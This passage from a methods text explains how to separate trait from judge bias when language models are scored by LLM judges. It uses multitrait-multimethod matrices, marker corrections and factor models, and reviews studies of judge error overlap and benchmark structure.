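Campbell and Fiske read the matrix by four criteria. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity. The other three criteria concern discriminant validity. These same-trait correlations should exceed both the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method and those between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods the researcher uses, which can be checked only with three or more traits.

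Most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected from the psychological literature failed their validity criteria. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates, and the ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, almost as high as the ratings' reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.80. The honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty.

A study of attitudes to authority is closer to the problem with language models. In interviews, people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64, which on its own would have suggested a general attitude to authority. But the researchers had also measured both attitudes with a checklist. Attitude to the father in the interview correlated at only 0.19 with attitude to the boss on the checklist, and attitude to the boss in the interview correlated at 0.08 with attitude to the father on the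 checklist. Even the two measures of attitude to the boss correlated at only −0.10. Campbell and Fiske concluded that there was no evidence of a general attitude. Similarly, an evaluator who has marks for honesty and harmlessness from only one judge can't tell whether a correlation between them comes from the traits or from the judge.

### Two traits and two judges

The worked example again has shares of 50% for the trait, 30% for the judge and 20% for noise, and a true correlation of 0.2. Two judges with unrelated biases now mark both traits. The reliabilities are in brackets.

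| | Honesty, judge A | Harmlessness, judge A | Honesty, judge B | Harmlessness, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, judge A | (0.8) | | | |
| Harmlessness, judge A | 0.4 | (0.8) | | |
| Honesty, judge B | 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.8) | |
| Harmlessness, judge B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | (0.8) |

The entries of 0.4 and 0.1 were already worked out for one judge and for two, respectively. The new entry, 0.5, is the correlation between the two judges' marks for the same trait. These marks have only the trait in common.

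That entry estimates the trait share, which is the figure needed to recover the true correlation: 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. If the trait share differs between judges or between traits, the same result comes from taking geometric means:

r(T₁, T₂) = √[r(honesty A, harmlessness B) · r(honesty B, harmlessness A)] / √[r(honesty A, honesty B) · r(harmlessness A, harmlessness B)]

where the letters stand for the judges and the estimate takes the sign of the correlations in the numerator. The matrix also gives the size of the method effect. Replacing the second judge with the first raises the correlation between the traits from 0.1 to 0.4, and the difference of 0.3 is the judge's share of the variance.

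### When the judges share a bias

All of this assumes that the judges' biases are unrelated. If their method parts correlate at 0.5, every correlation between one judge's marks and the other's rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

| Correlation of the judges' biases | Same trait, different judges | Different traits, same judge | Different traits, different judges | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
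| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The estimate of 0.38 is nearly twice the true value, and nothing in the matrix reveals the error. The results look better than before, because agreement between the judges rises from 0.5 to 0.65 and the same-trait entries exceed the same-judge entries by a wider margin. The apparent method effect also halves, from 0.3 to 0.15. Two judges with identical biases are in effect one judge, so the ratio is no better than correcting a single judge's correlation for unreliability.

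Campbell and Fiske noted that overlapping methods raise every entry in a block of the matrix, including those meant to show validity, but that the gap between same-trait and different-trait entries remains. The gap is 0.4 in every row of the table, so a researcher can still conclude that honesty and harmlessness are distinguishable, but can't tell from the gap how strongly they correlate.

Their advice to include traits that ought to be independent suggests a way to correct for the shared bias. Suppose the judges also mark how formally each model writes, and formality is truly unrelated to honesty. If the shared bias affects formality as much as the other traits, one judge's formality marks will correlate at 0.15 with the other's honesty marks. Subtracting 0.15 from both parts of the ratio gives (0.25 − 0.15) / (0.65 − 0.15) = 0.2. Such a control trait is hard to find, because capability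 may affect nearly everything a judge can mark.

### Do judges from different providers share errors?

Language models used as judges can share biases because they learn from overlapping text, their developers train them in similar ways, and evaluators usually give them the same rubric. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much judges' errors overlap when they pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, they were right 71% of the time and their errors correlated at 0.60.

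Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. On RewardBench, errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and at 0.40 among three Gemini models. The cause is unclear. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on preference data to test whether such training makes errors more alike, but the average correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

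The errors of frontier judges correlated far less with those of small open-weight judges, at 0.07 on RewardBench. This is partly because the open-weight judges were wrong about three times as often, and errors with such different frequencies cannot correlate above roughly 0.5. Still, adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the panel's effective size on RewardBench, from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. On the safety data, where both groups were about equally accurate, the effective size rose from 2.0 to 3.1.

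These figures describe errors on individual pairs of responses, whereas the method part of a score is a judge's lasting bias towards particular models. The figures are therefore not estimates of the 0.5 in the worked example. Shared errors will distort model averages only if they depend on something that some models do more than others, such as sounding confident. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the reference labels, which would cause every good judge to be marked wrong on the same pairs.

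Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports similar overlap on a different task. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Five judges were enough to reach 90% of that figure. Simulations suggested that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting on this task.

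### Agreement depends on the trait

Numerical scores are closer to what an evaluator correlates. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models from seven providers score the question-and-answer sessions of 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, using identical definitions and scales. The correlations between providers on the same measure are same-trait, different-judge entries in the matrix. They averaged 0.52 but varied widely.

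| Measure | Mean rank correlation between providers | Variance common to all providers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% |
| Innovation | 0.76 | 52% |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 21% |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 26% |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 13% |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 4% |

The two columns can differ because the variance includes differences in overall level, which don't affect correlations. For uncertainty, 62% of the variance comes from some providers giving every call higher scores than other providers do.

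Integrity is the measure closest to honesty, and one provider's integrity scores only weakly predict another's. Averaging scores across providers improves reliability. Boustanifar and Mansouri calculate a reliability of 0.76 for the average of seven providers' integrity scores, and their variance estimates imply that reaching 0.8 would take nine providers. But the calculation counts any bias common to all seven as part of the trait, so it doesn't limit how large the kind of error in the table above could be.

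Agreement can be low even when judges notice the same evidence. In one call, Best Buy's management discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the discussion and scored political risk at 0.75, while Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but scored political risk at 0. The difference was in whether each model counted tariffs as political risk. For the specificity ratio, agreement was low because the models miscounted words. The ratio divides the number of specific words by the total number of words, and the models' word counts ranged from a tenth of the true figure to more than twice it. Substituting the true count raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.47.

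The seven models were inexpensive ones from 2025. When Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google, the correlation between the two providers rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio and from 0.68 to 0.73 for management clarity. The correlation for sentiment, already 0.91, barely changed. They did not rescore integrity. The matrix does not show whether the higher agreement comes from better reading or from more similar biases.

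### Two questionnaires, one respondent

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 language models two questionnaires measuring the Big Five, one with 300 items and one with 44. Their paper, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, is an early and much-cited use of the matrix on language models, with the two questionnaires as the methods. Each model answered both under 1,250 combinations of prompt wording and short self-description, such as liking to remodel homes. The correlations are calculated across these combinations within one model, so each combination is treated as a simulated respondent.

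The two measures of the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, the strongest models in the comparison, and close to zero for models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Serapio-García and colleagues also required same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait ones by at least 0.40 on average, and GPT-4o passed with a difference of 0.48. Its correlations between different traits on different questionnaires therefore still averaged about 0.42 in absolute value. Dividing this by the same-trait correlation of 0.90 gives 0.47, a strong relationship for traits that are only weakly related in people. The same calculation gives 0.67 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

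The methods were far from independent, because both were self-report questionnaires and the same model answered both with the same prompt combinations. A self-description or answer format that raised ratings would have raised them on both questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum, running from agreement between maximally similar methods to agreement between maximally different ones. A correlation of 0.90 between two such questionnaires lies near the reliability end.

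Later work has largely weakened the case for treating these scores as traits. Contreras reviews several critical studies. Dorner and colleagues (2023) found that models agreed with opposite statements by up to 1.5 scale points and that their answers showed no sign of the Big Five structure. Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that rewording a prompt could nearly reverse a model's profile. Meyer and colleagues' test with reverse-keyed items, described earlier, gives similar evidence about differences between models. Part of the 2023 result still holds: a model told to play an extravert answers both questionnaires like one. Serapio-García and colleagues showed that such instructions also change the social-media posts it writes. This is evidence that models can follow a description of a personality, but not that they have one by default.

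### Self-description against behaviour

Contreras compared models' self-descriptions with ratings by people and by language-model judges, which are distinct methods. The five traits came from the models' own answers to items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing ambiguous requests, so a failure to converge could not be attributed to a vocabulary made for people. To prevent favouritism, no judge rated models from its own provider.

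The same-trait correlations across models were:

| Trait | Self-description and people | Self-description and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, is the clearest failure. People and judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' self-descriptions matched neither set of ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

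Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two methods disagree about a trait. Both methods may fail to measure it, one may fail, or the trait may not be a single thing. People and judges agree on guardedness and boldness, so self-description is most likely the method that fails to measure them. Self-descriptions also varied with the format of the question. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies by describing a scenario and offering four possible responses, the resulting order of the models was unrelated to the order from the direct statements (an average correlation of −0.07). People and judges barely agree on deference, so any of the three explanations could apply to it.

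People and judges are not fully independent methods, because they rated responses using the same five statements, and the 300 responses people rated were among the 2,500 the judges rated. If a model happened to give an unusually cautious answer, it would have looked cautious to both. This raises their agreement somewhat, though the many other responses the judges rated dilute the effect.

The table tests convergence. Contreras also used a multitrait-multimethod matrix to test discrimination, correlating the five self-described traits with the Big Five traits from a standard questionnaire. None of the 25 correlations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the largest was 0.53, and a sample of 25 models is too small to rule out a moderate overlap. Both sets of scores also came from self-ratings on the same five-point scale, so the shared method could have produced a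 correlation between them.

The interpretation of two other matrices depends heavily on which correlation is used. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) scored psychological traits in people's posts with a word-list program and with a language model, and the two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. The paper attributes this to differences in calibration, because the two methods often agreed on which traits were higher than others within a post. But a difference in scale or level can't lower a correlation. The methods could agree within posts because both give most posts a similar profile, and in that case the agreement would not help to tell one person from another.

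*EviDial* (2026) reports a more favourable matrix, with nine symptoms of depression as traits and five protocols as methods. The scores recorded whether each symptom could be assessed. Correlations for the same symptom under different protocols averaged 0.74, and correlations between different symptoms under the same protocol averaged 0.31. After the researchers subtracted each participant's mean, these averages fell to 0.62 and −0.07. The correlation between different symptoms therefore came from differences in how easy participants were to assess overall. Subtracting the mean itself pushes correlations below zero, as constant-sum scoring does. The researchers caution that the figures do not establish validity.

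### Perturbations as methods

Sakhawat and colleagues propose a version of the matrix in which the methods are ways of changing a prompt: rewording or translating it, adding a persona, extending the conversation or changing how the model reasons. The traits are instability, position (where a model's answers lie relative to a reference point) and coverage (how wide a range of views they span). Their framework expresses nine existing metrics as distances and spans in one geometric space.

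The framework is more a proposal than a test. Its central table assigns each metric to a trait and a kind of perturbation but contains no correlations. The design is also not crossed. Five perturbations measure instability, two measure position and only one measures coverage, so coverage has no second method whose results could converge with the first. The framework defines the three traits as independent, but showing that they are would require a matrix of scores. It also excludes arithmetic, formal logic and code, because a one-character change there can reverse the meaning of an output.

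Treating instability as a trait is also odd because instability consists of the differences the methods produce. Campbell and Fiske would have accepted this, since they thought the line between trait and method depends on the researcher's purpose. A habit of agreeing, for example, is a nuisance in one study and the subject of another. But a researcher has to draw the line before reading the matrix. If sensitivity to translation counts as a trait, translation can't also be the method used to test it.

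Existing benchmarks seldom allow a complete multitrait-multimethod matrix. Desai and colleagues had to adapt the approach to their 56 benchmarks because nobody had measured every concept by every method.

### A design for an evaluation team

A team that builds its own evaluation can plan from the start to measure every trait with every method. The smallest design that fills all four kinds of entry in the correlation matrix has two traits and two judges. Each trait has its own prompts, and each judge scores both traits, using a separate call for each score.

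Both judges should mark every response, but the team should correlate judge A's marks on the odd-numbered prompts with judge B's marks on the even-numbered ones, and vice versa. If the correlated marks came from the same responses, chance variation in those responses would count as agreement about the trait. In the worked example, if half of the noise came from the responses, the marks of two judges reading the same ones would correlate at 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the estimated correlation between the traits would fall from 0.2 to 0.17. Comparing each judge's odd and even marks also gives the reliabilities.

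With 24 models and 100 prompts for each trait, the costs are:

| Design | Calls for responses | Calls to judges |
|---|---|---|
| Two traits, two judges | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| With a control trait | 7,200 | 14,400 |
| With a control trait and a third judge | 7,200 | 21,600 |
| The same, with a multiple-choice version of every prompt | 14,400 | 21,600 |

The control trait is the first addition worth making, because without it a bias common to both judges cannot be detected. Adding a third judge gives three pairs to compare. If one pair produces a much higher correlation between different traits than the other two, those judges probably share a bias. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest mixing a frontier judge with an open-weight one, if the weaker judge is accurate enough on a few hundred responses that people have already marked.

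A fixed key scores the multiple-choice version, so it cannot share the judges' biases. But as with the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, changing the format may also change which trait is measured, so low agreement between the formats would be hard to interpret.

Contreras's rule that judges may not score models from their own provider is sensible, but it leaves gaps in the matrix. A team can keep these gaps small by picking judges from companies with few models in the sample, and it should compute each correlation using only the models that both judges scored.

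Human ratings are the best check on biases common to all language models, and they need not cover everything. Contreras paid 151 people $2.50 each for 906 ratings, or about $380 before fees. The reliabilities of these ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, raising them to 0.8 would take 2.5 to nine times as many ratings and cost roughly $900 to $3,400. If money is short, self-description is the method to leave out, since it tracked behaviour so poorly and took 258,000 calls in that study, though the calls were short. A team that includes a questionnaire should reverse half of its items.

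The precision of the result depends more on the number of models than on the number of calls. With 24 models, a drop in correlation from 0.4 under one judge to 0.1 under two could easily be due to chance. The smallest design can detect only a large artifact, such as a correlation of 0.7 that vanishes when the judges differ. Doubling the number of models reduces uncertainty more than doubling the number of prompts and costs the same, as long as the new models are not closely related to the old ones.

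A team that has kept its transcripts can add a method without generating new conversations. Petrova and Burden's 217 honesty scenarios and 104 safety scenarios produced 7,704 conversations across 24 models, so scoring them all again with another judge would take 7,704 calls.

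## Statistical models that separate trait from method

An evaluator who has already collected the scores may have marks from only one judge, or incomplete marks from several. Statistical models can still estimate how much of a correlation comes from the instrument, but each replaces the missing data with an assumption. The models that need the least data assume so much that they are close to useless.

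### Two quick checks

Harman's single-factor test uses only the scores. The researcher runs one factor analysis or principal component analysis on all of them and checks how much of the variance the first dimension accounts for. If it is less than half, the researcher concludes that a shared method is not a serious problem.

If one judge marks ten unrelated traits, and the scores have the usual shares of 50% trait, 30% judge and 20% noise, every pair of scores correlates at 0.3. The first component then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 37% of the variance, so the scores pass even though the judge produced all of the correlation. Scores can also fail when all of their correlation is real. If ten traits correlate at 0.6 and an unbiased judge's marks are 80% trait and 20% noise, the scores correlate at 0.48 and the first component accounts for 53% of the variance.

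A shared trait and a shared method both make scores rise and fall together, so researchers cannot tell from the size of the first component which one is responsible. Researchers who study capability treat a first component that explains 66% to 90% of the variance as evidence of a general ability, but under Harman's rule the same figures would be evidence of a faulty instrument.

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio divides the correlation between items for different traits by the correlation between items for the same trait. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė applied it to simulated survey answers, with a limit of 0.85. Suppose that each item is a batch of responses and one judge marks them all. Two honesty batches correlate at 0.8, because they share both the trait and the judge, and an honesty batch correlates with a harmlessness batch at 0.4. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which is below the limit,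 so the traits are correctly classed as distinct. But 0.5 is a poor estimate of the correlation between the traits, which is really 0.2. The shared judge inflates the ratio, and Spearman's correction gives the same figure for the same reason.

The ratio can also make identical traits look distinct. Suppose honesty and harmlessness were the same trait. If one judge scored honesty, another scored harmlessness, and their biases were unrelated, the ratio would be only 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63.

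A related check is whether a trait accounts for at least half of the variance in its items. In an example from Podsakoff and colleagues, the trait appears to account for 65%. If 24% of the items' variance comes from an uncontrolled method, the trait accounts for only 41%, and the scale should have failed the check.

### Subtracting a marker

Lindell and Whitney proposed a correction in 2001 that needs one extra score. The researcher has the same judge mark a control trait, called a marker. Since the marker is unrelated to the other traits, any correlation it shows must come from the judge. The correction is

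r(adjusted) = (r − r(marker)) / (1 − r(marker))

Suppose the marker is how formally each model writes, and the judge's bias also makes up 30% of the variance in the formality scores. Formality then correlates at 0.3 with both honesty and harmlessness. The observed correlation of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.14, which is the correlation the scores would have without the judge's bias but with their noise. To remove the noise as well, the 1 in the denominator is replaced with the reliability, which gives (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2, the true value.

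The arithmetic works because the judge's bias affects formality exactly as much as it affects the two traits. This assumption is the most likely to fail, and the result is sensitive to it. The marker must also be unrelated to both traits.

| The marker | Its correlation with each trait score | Estimate after correcting for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, bias is 30% of its variance | 0.30 | 0.20 |
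| Unrelated, bias is 10% of its variance | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Unrelated, bias is 60% of its variance | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Correlates at 0.2 with both traits, bias is 30% | 0.40 | 0 |

In the last row, the marker trait correlates with honesty and harmlessness as strongly as they correlate with each other, so the correction completely removes a real correlation. The method also fails when a judge has opposite biases on the two traits, because the marker then correlates positively with one score and negatively with the other, leaving no single value to subtract.

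Small samples also make the marker correlation imprecise. With 24 models, the 95% interval around a marker correlation of 0.3 runs from −0.12 to 0.63. *Marker Variable Choice, Reporting, and Interpretation* reviewed 398 articles and 41 dissertations that used the technique and found that researchers chose inappropriate markers and reported too little about them.

A second marker removes the need for equal effects. If the two markers are unrelated to each other and to both traits, the covariance that the judge adds to honesty and harmlessness is

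r(honesty, first marker) · r(harmlessness, second marker) / r(first marker, second marker)

When bias is only 10% of the markers' variance, this correctly gives 0.17 × 0.17 / 0.10 = 0.3. Williams, Hartman and Cavazotte (2010), in *Method Variance and Marker Variables*, extended the marker technique to confirmatory factor models, which can let the strength of the bias vary between scores. In 2009, Richardson, Simmering and Sturman simulated three after-the-fact corrections, and only the factor-model version of the marker technique proved of some value. One of the others was Lindell and Whitney's original technique. The third adds a method factor without measuring any marker, so that factor can absorb a real correlation between the traits.

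### Factors for traits and factors for judges

If several judges have marked several traits, the researcher has a multitrait-multimethod matrix and can fit a model to the whole of it. In a confirmatory factor model the researcher decides in advance which factors affect which scores. The score that judge k gives for trait j is

X(j,k) = λ(j,k) · T(j) + β(j,k) · M(k) + noise

where T(j) is the trait, M(k) is the judge's bias, and the loadings λ and β say how strongly each affects this score. The traits may correlate with one another and so may the biases, but no trait may correlate with any bias. A program then searches for the values that best reproduce the observed correlations.

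There must be at least as many observed variances and covariances as unknowns. A common alternative model drops the judge factors and lets the noise terms of scores from the same judge correlate freely, which changes the number of unknowns.

| Design | Variances and covariances observed | Unknowns with judge factors | Unknowns with correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 traits, 2 judges | 10 | 14 | 11 |
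| 3 traits, 2 judges | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| 2 traits, 3 judges | 21 | 22 | 16 |
| 3 traits, 3 judges | 45 | 33 | 30 |

The smallest design cannot estimate every parameter of either model, but it can still give the correlation between the traits when the judges' biases are unrelated, because the loadings cancel in the ratio of geometric means. Having as many observed correlations as parameters does not guarantee a unique solution. With three traits, two judges and correlated noise, the two numbers are equal, but raising all of one judge's trait loadings and lowering all of the other's in proportion leaves the correlations between judges unchanged.

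The model with judge factors has a deeper problem. Suppose that every score has the same trait share and the same judge share, that all the traits correlate equally, and that all the biases do. The matrix then contains only three different correlations, however many traits and judges there are, and the model has four unknowns to fit to them. Take the matrix from the earlier case of two judges with a shared bias, where the entries are 0.65 for the same trait and different judges, 0.40 for different traits and the same judge, and 0.25 when both differ. All of these solutions reproduce it perfectly:

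| Correlation of the traits | Trait share | Judge share | Correlation of the biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0.63 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 0.38 | 65% | 15% | 0 |

Real matrices are never quite so regular, so one solution may fit slightly better. But if the loadings are nearly equal, the choice depends on small differences that may be noise. The estimation then fails to converge or gives an impossible answer, such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1. The model with correlated noise avoids this by assuming that judges have unrelated biases, which is equivalent to choosing the last row of the table. That assumption is risky for language-model judges, because their errors overlap even when they come from different companies. A study of 24 models is also too small to estimate a design with 33 unknowns.

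### How large is method variance?

Most estimates of method variance in people come from models of this kind. In the seven meta-analyses that Podsakoff and colleagues collect, estimates of the share of variance due to method range from 18% to 32%. Lance and colleagues (2010), who are among the sceptics about the harm method variance does, produced one of the two lowest estimates. Across 18 matrices, they attributed 40% of the variance to trait, 18% to method and 42% to noise.

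They argue that noise roughly cancels the inflation. With their shares of trait and method variance, two traits that truly correlate at 0.3 would show an observed correlation of 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.18 = 0.30 when one method measures both. Correlations from a single questionnaire would therefore be about right on average. Spector (2006), who asked whether method variance was an "urban legend", argued that if a questionnaire added the same amount to everything it measures, all of its scales would correlate at some minimum level. Many pairs of scales do not correlate at all.

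In reply, Podsakoff and colleagues gathered 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses that reported results both for ratings from one person and for ratings from different people. Correlations were on average 1.61 to 2.51 times as large when the ratings came from one person, depending on whether the two variables were favourable or unfavourable. Separating the measurements in time mattered less, with ratios from 0.94 to 1.44.

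The two sets of evidence conflict less than they seem to. With Lance's shares and a true correlation of 0.3, two different methods with unrelated biases would show a correlation of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. A single method would show 0.30, which is 2.5 times as much but equals the true correlation. Podsakoff and colleagues compare the single-method result with what a different source would give, which noise pulls well below the truth, whereas Lance and colleagues compare it with the truth itself. However, the inflation from a shared method and the reduction from noise cancel only on average. With the same shares, unrelated traits measured by one method would correlate at 0.18, and traits that truly correlate at 0.6 would show 0.42, so a researcher cannot rely on the cancellation when testing whether two particular traits are related.

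A marker reanalysis in *Common Method Variance in IS Research* supports the sceptics. It covered 216 correlations from information systems research and estimated the inflation at about 0.10 or less, with most of the significant correlations remaining significant. The true inflation could be larger, however, because a marker that the bias barely affects removes too little of it, as the second row of the marker table shows. Podsakoff and colleagues also count *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, a review of human resource management research, among the works that describe the danger as exaggerated.

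The evidence best fits the view that the size of method effects varies from measure to measure. Spector, Rosen and colleagues argue in *A New Perspective on Method Variance* (2019) that several sources affect each measured variable, so using the same method is not enough to inflate a correlation. Examples in the 2024 review that their coauthor Larry Williams worked on with Podsakoff also suggest that the size varies. In one study of job stress, the average correlation with job satisfaction was 0.21 when the researchers controlled for item wording and 0.50 when they did not. Studies that used the same number of scale points for two measures found a relationship 39% stronger than studies that did not, but sharing a scale format seems to have had no effect.

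Spector's argument about a minimum correlation also applies to language models. In Desai and colleagues' data, pairs of safety benchmarks often had correlations near or below zero, which would be surprising if one strong method effect moved all the scores in the same direction. These correlations do not rule out biases that affect only some pairs or that move scores in opposite directions.

### General and specific factors

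A bifactor model gives every item two sources besides noise, a general factor g that affects all items and a specific factor s that affects only the items in its own group:

x = λ · g + γ · s + noise

A bifactor model explains each score by a general factor, g, and a factor specific to the score's group, with all factors uncorrelated. If the groups are traits, g can reflect the judge but look like a general factor of alignment or ability. Suppose one judge marks many batches of responses for each of several unrelated traits, and batches for the same trait correlate at 0.8 and batches for different traits at 0.3. A bifactor model fits these correlations perfectly, with 30% of the variance due to g and 50% to the specific factors. Because the traits are unrelated, g in this case comes from the judge.

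In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted bifactor and competing statistical models to the largest public set of results on language models. The data were answers by 4,287 open language models to more than 20,000 items from the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped taking entries in March 2025. Fitting all the items at once was impractical, so they drew 400 small random sets of items, fitted six statistical models to each set and summarised the results.

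The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far a model improves on one in which nothing correlates, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. The standardised residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations, where 0.08 or less counts as good. As a check on overfitting, Hardy and colleagues also predicted answers they had held back, scoring the predictions by AUC, for which 0.5 is chance. The medians were:

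| Model | CFI | SRMR | AUC on held-back answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated benchmark factors | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| General factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

The last model fits best, but it predicts held-out answers little better than chance, and Hardy and colleagues preferred the plain bifactor model. Neither model meets the usual standard for fit on CFI or SRMR. Even the best model of these benchmarks as measuring a general ability plus specific ones leaves a good deal of correlation unexplained.

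They also refitted the models after shuffling which items belonged to which benchmark. In their pooled estimates, the single-factor model had a CFI of 0.760, while the bifactor model had a CFI of 0.843 with the true labels and 0.046 lower with shuffled ones. A little over half of the bifactor model's 0.083 gain therefore depends on the benchmarks being real groups, and the rest comes from having more parameters. This means that a bifactor model fitting better than a one-factor model is, by itself, weaker evidence of real benchmark groups than it seems.

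The appendix explains that if the evaluated models differ in some characteristic z that the analysis leaves out, such as how well they keep to a required format, and z affects items a and b with strengths b(a) and b(b), then z adds b(a) · b(b) · σ²(z) to the items' covariance. This added covariance is the method term. To find such pairs, Hardy and colleagues estimated how much correlation remained between each pair of items after accounting for the factors, and they found leftover correlations under every statistical model they tried. They warn that the calculation can locate a misfit but not identify its cause, which could be a shared format, overlapping content or a missing ability.

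The factors overpredicted the correlation between MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, and IFEval, which tests following precise instructions. Models with the leaderboard's "chat template" label scored higher on the specific factor for IFEval and lower on the one for MuSR. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may weaken its flexible reasoning. But a chat template is also a way of laying out the prompt, and a layout that raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other would produce the same pattern without any loss of ability.

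Ranking the models by the general factor, after adjusting for size, tuning and submitter, changed the top of the leaderboard most. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original, and about 90% of the models in the original top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%.

### Model size and the dominant factor

Kearns tested whether a factor model of the same leaderboard works better if it includes the size of each evaluated model. The analysis covered 19 sets of reasoning puzzles and compared four exploratory five-factor models, in which every factor may affect every score. The factor models differed in whether they used raw or logit-transformed scores, and in whether the evaluated models' parameter counts could influence the factors. The table gives the root-mean-square error of approximation, a measure of misfit for which 0.06 or less counts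 as excellent and 0.10 as acceptable.

| | Without model size | With model size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Logit-transformed scores | 0.062 | 0.068 |

Changing the scale helped. Adding size did not, though it improved two other criteria, AIC and BIC, which weigh a model's likelihood against its number of parameters. In 12 of 19 cases, Kearns's preferred model, which includes both changes, predicted scores on a puzzle set left out of the analysis better than principal components did. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

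Kearns concludes that the general ability found by Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a stand-in for size. The evidence for this is mixed. The dominant factor did correlate with size (R² = 0.47), but the change of scale split it, and the three large factors that replaced it were still related to size (R² between 0.38 and 0.55).

The fit in Kearns's study looks far better than in the study by Hardy and colleagues, with a CFI of up to 0.98, partly because Kearns analysed average scores on whole puzzle sets, which are much less noisy than single items, and let every factor affect every score. The better fit is not evidence about method effects. Kearns prefers factor analysis to principal components because a factor model has an error term for each test, which can absorb the quirks of that test's wording. But the error term captures only what is peculiar to one test. All 19 sets were multiple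 choice, and the leaderboard took the option to which a tested model gave the highest probability as its answer. Any effect this format has on a model's scores across all the sets therefore ends up in the factors.

### Thomson's overlapping abilities

Even with a perfect instrument, good fit would not prove that a model's factors are real. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson published *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* in reply to Spearman, who had inferred a general intelligence from the pattern of correlations among tests. Thomson used dice to generate scores that had no general factor but showed the same pattern.

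Suppose that there are many small abilities, all independent and equally important, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses a share p₁ of the abilities and another a share p₂, they will have a share p₁p₂ in common. Each score's variance is proportional to the number of abilities it uses, so the correlation is

r = p₁p₂ / √(p₁ · p₂) = √p₁ · √p₂

In a model with one general factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The correlation between two of Thomson's tests is also a product, with √p in place of each loading. A one-factor model therefore fits his tests perfectly, apart from chance variation in sampling.

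Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among their 12 tests of language models. The tests would show the same average correlation if each drew on a random 73% of a thousand independent abilities, even though all 12 would share only about 23 of them. Language models may well have a general ability, but these correlations are not enough to establish whether they do.

Training experiments could at least partly determine whether the scores depend on one underlying ability or many. If there is one, an intervention that raises it should raise every test score in proportion to the test's loading on that ability. If there are many, training a few of them should raise scores only on the tests that use them.

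### Splitting the covariance

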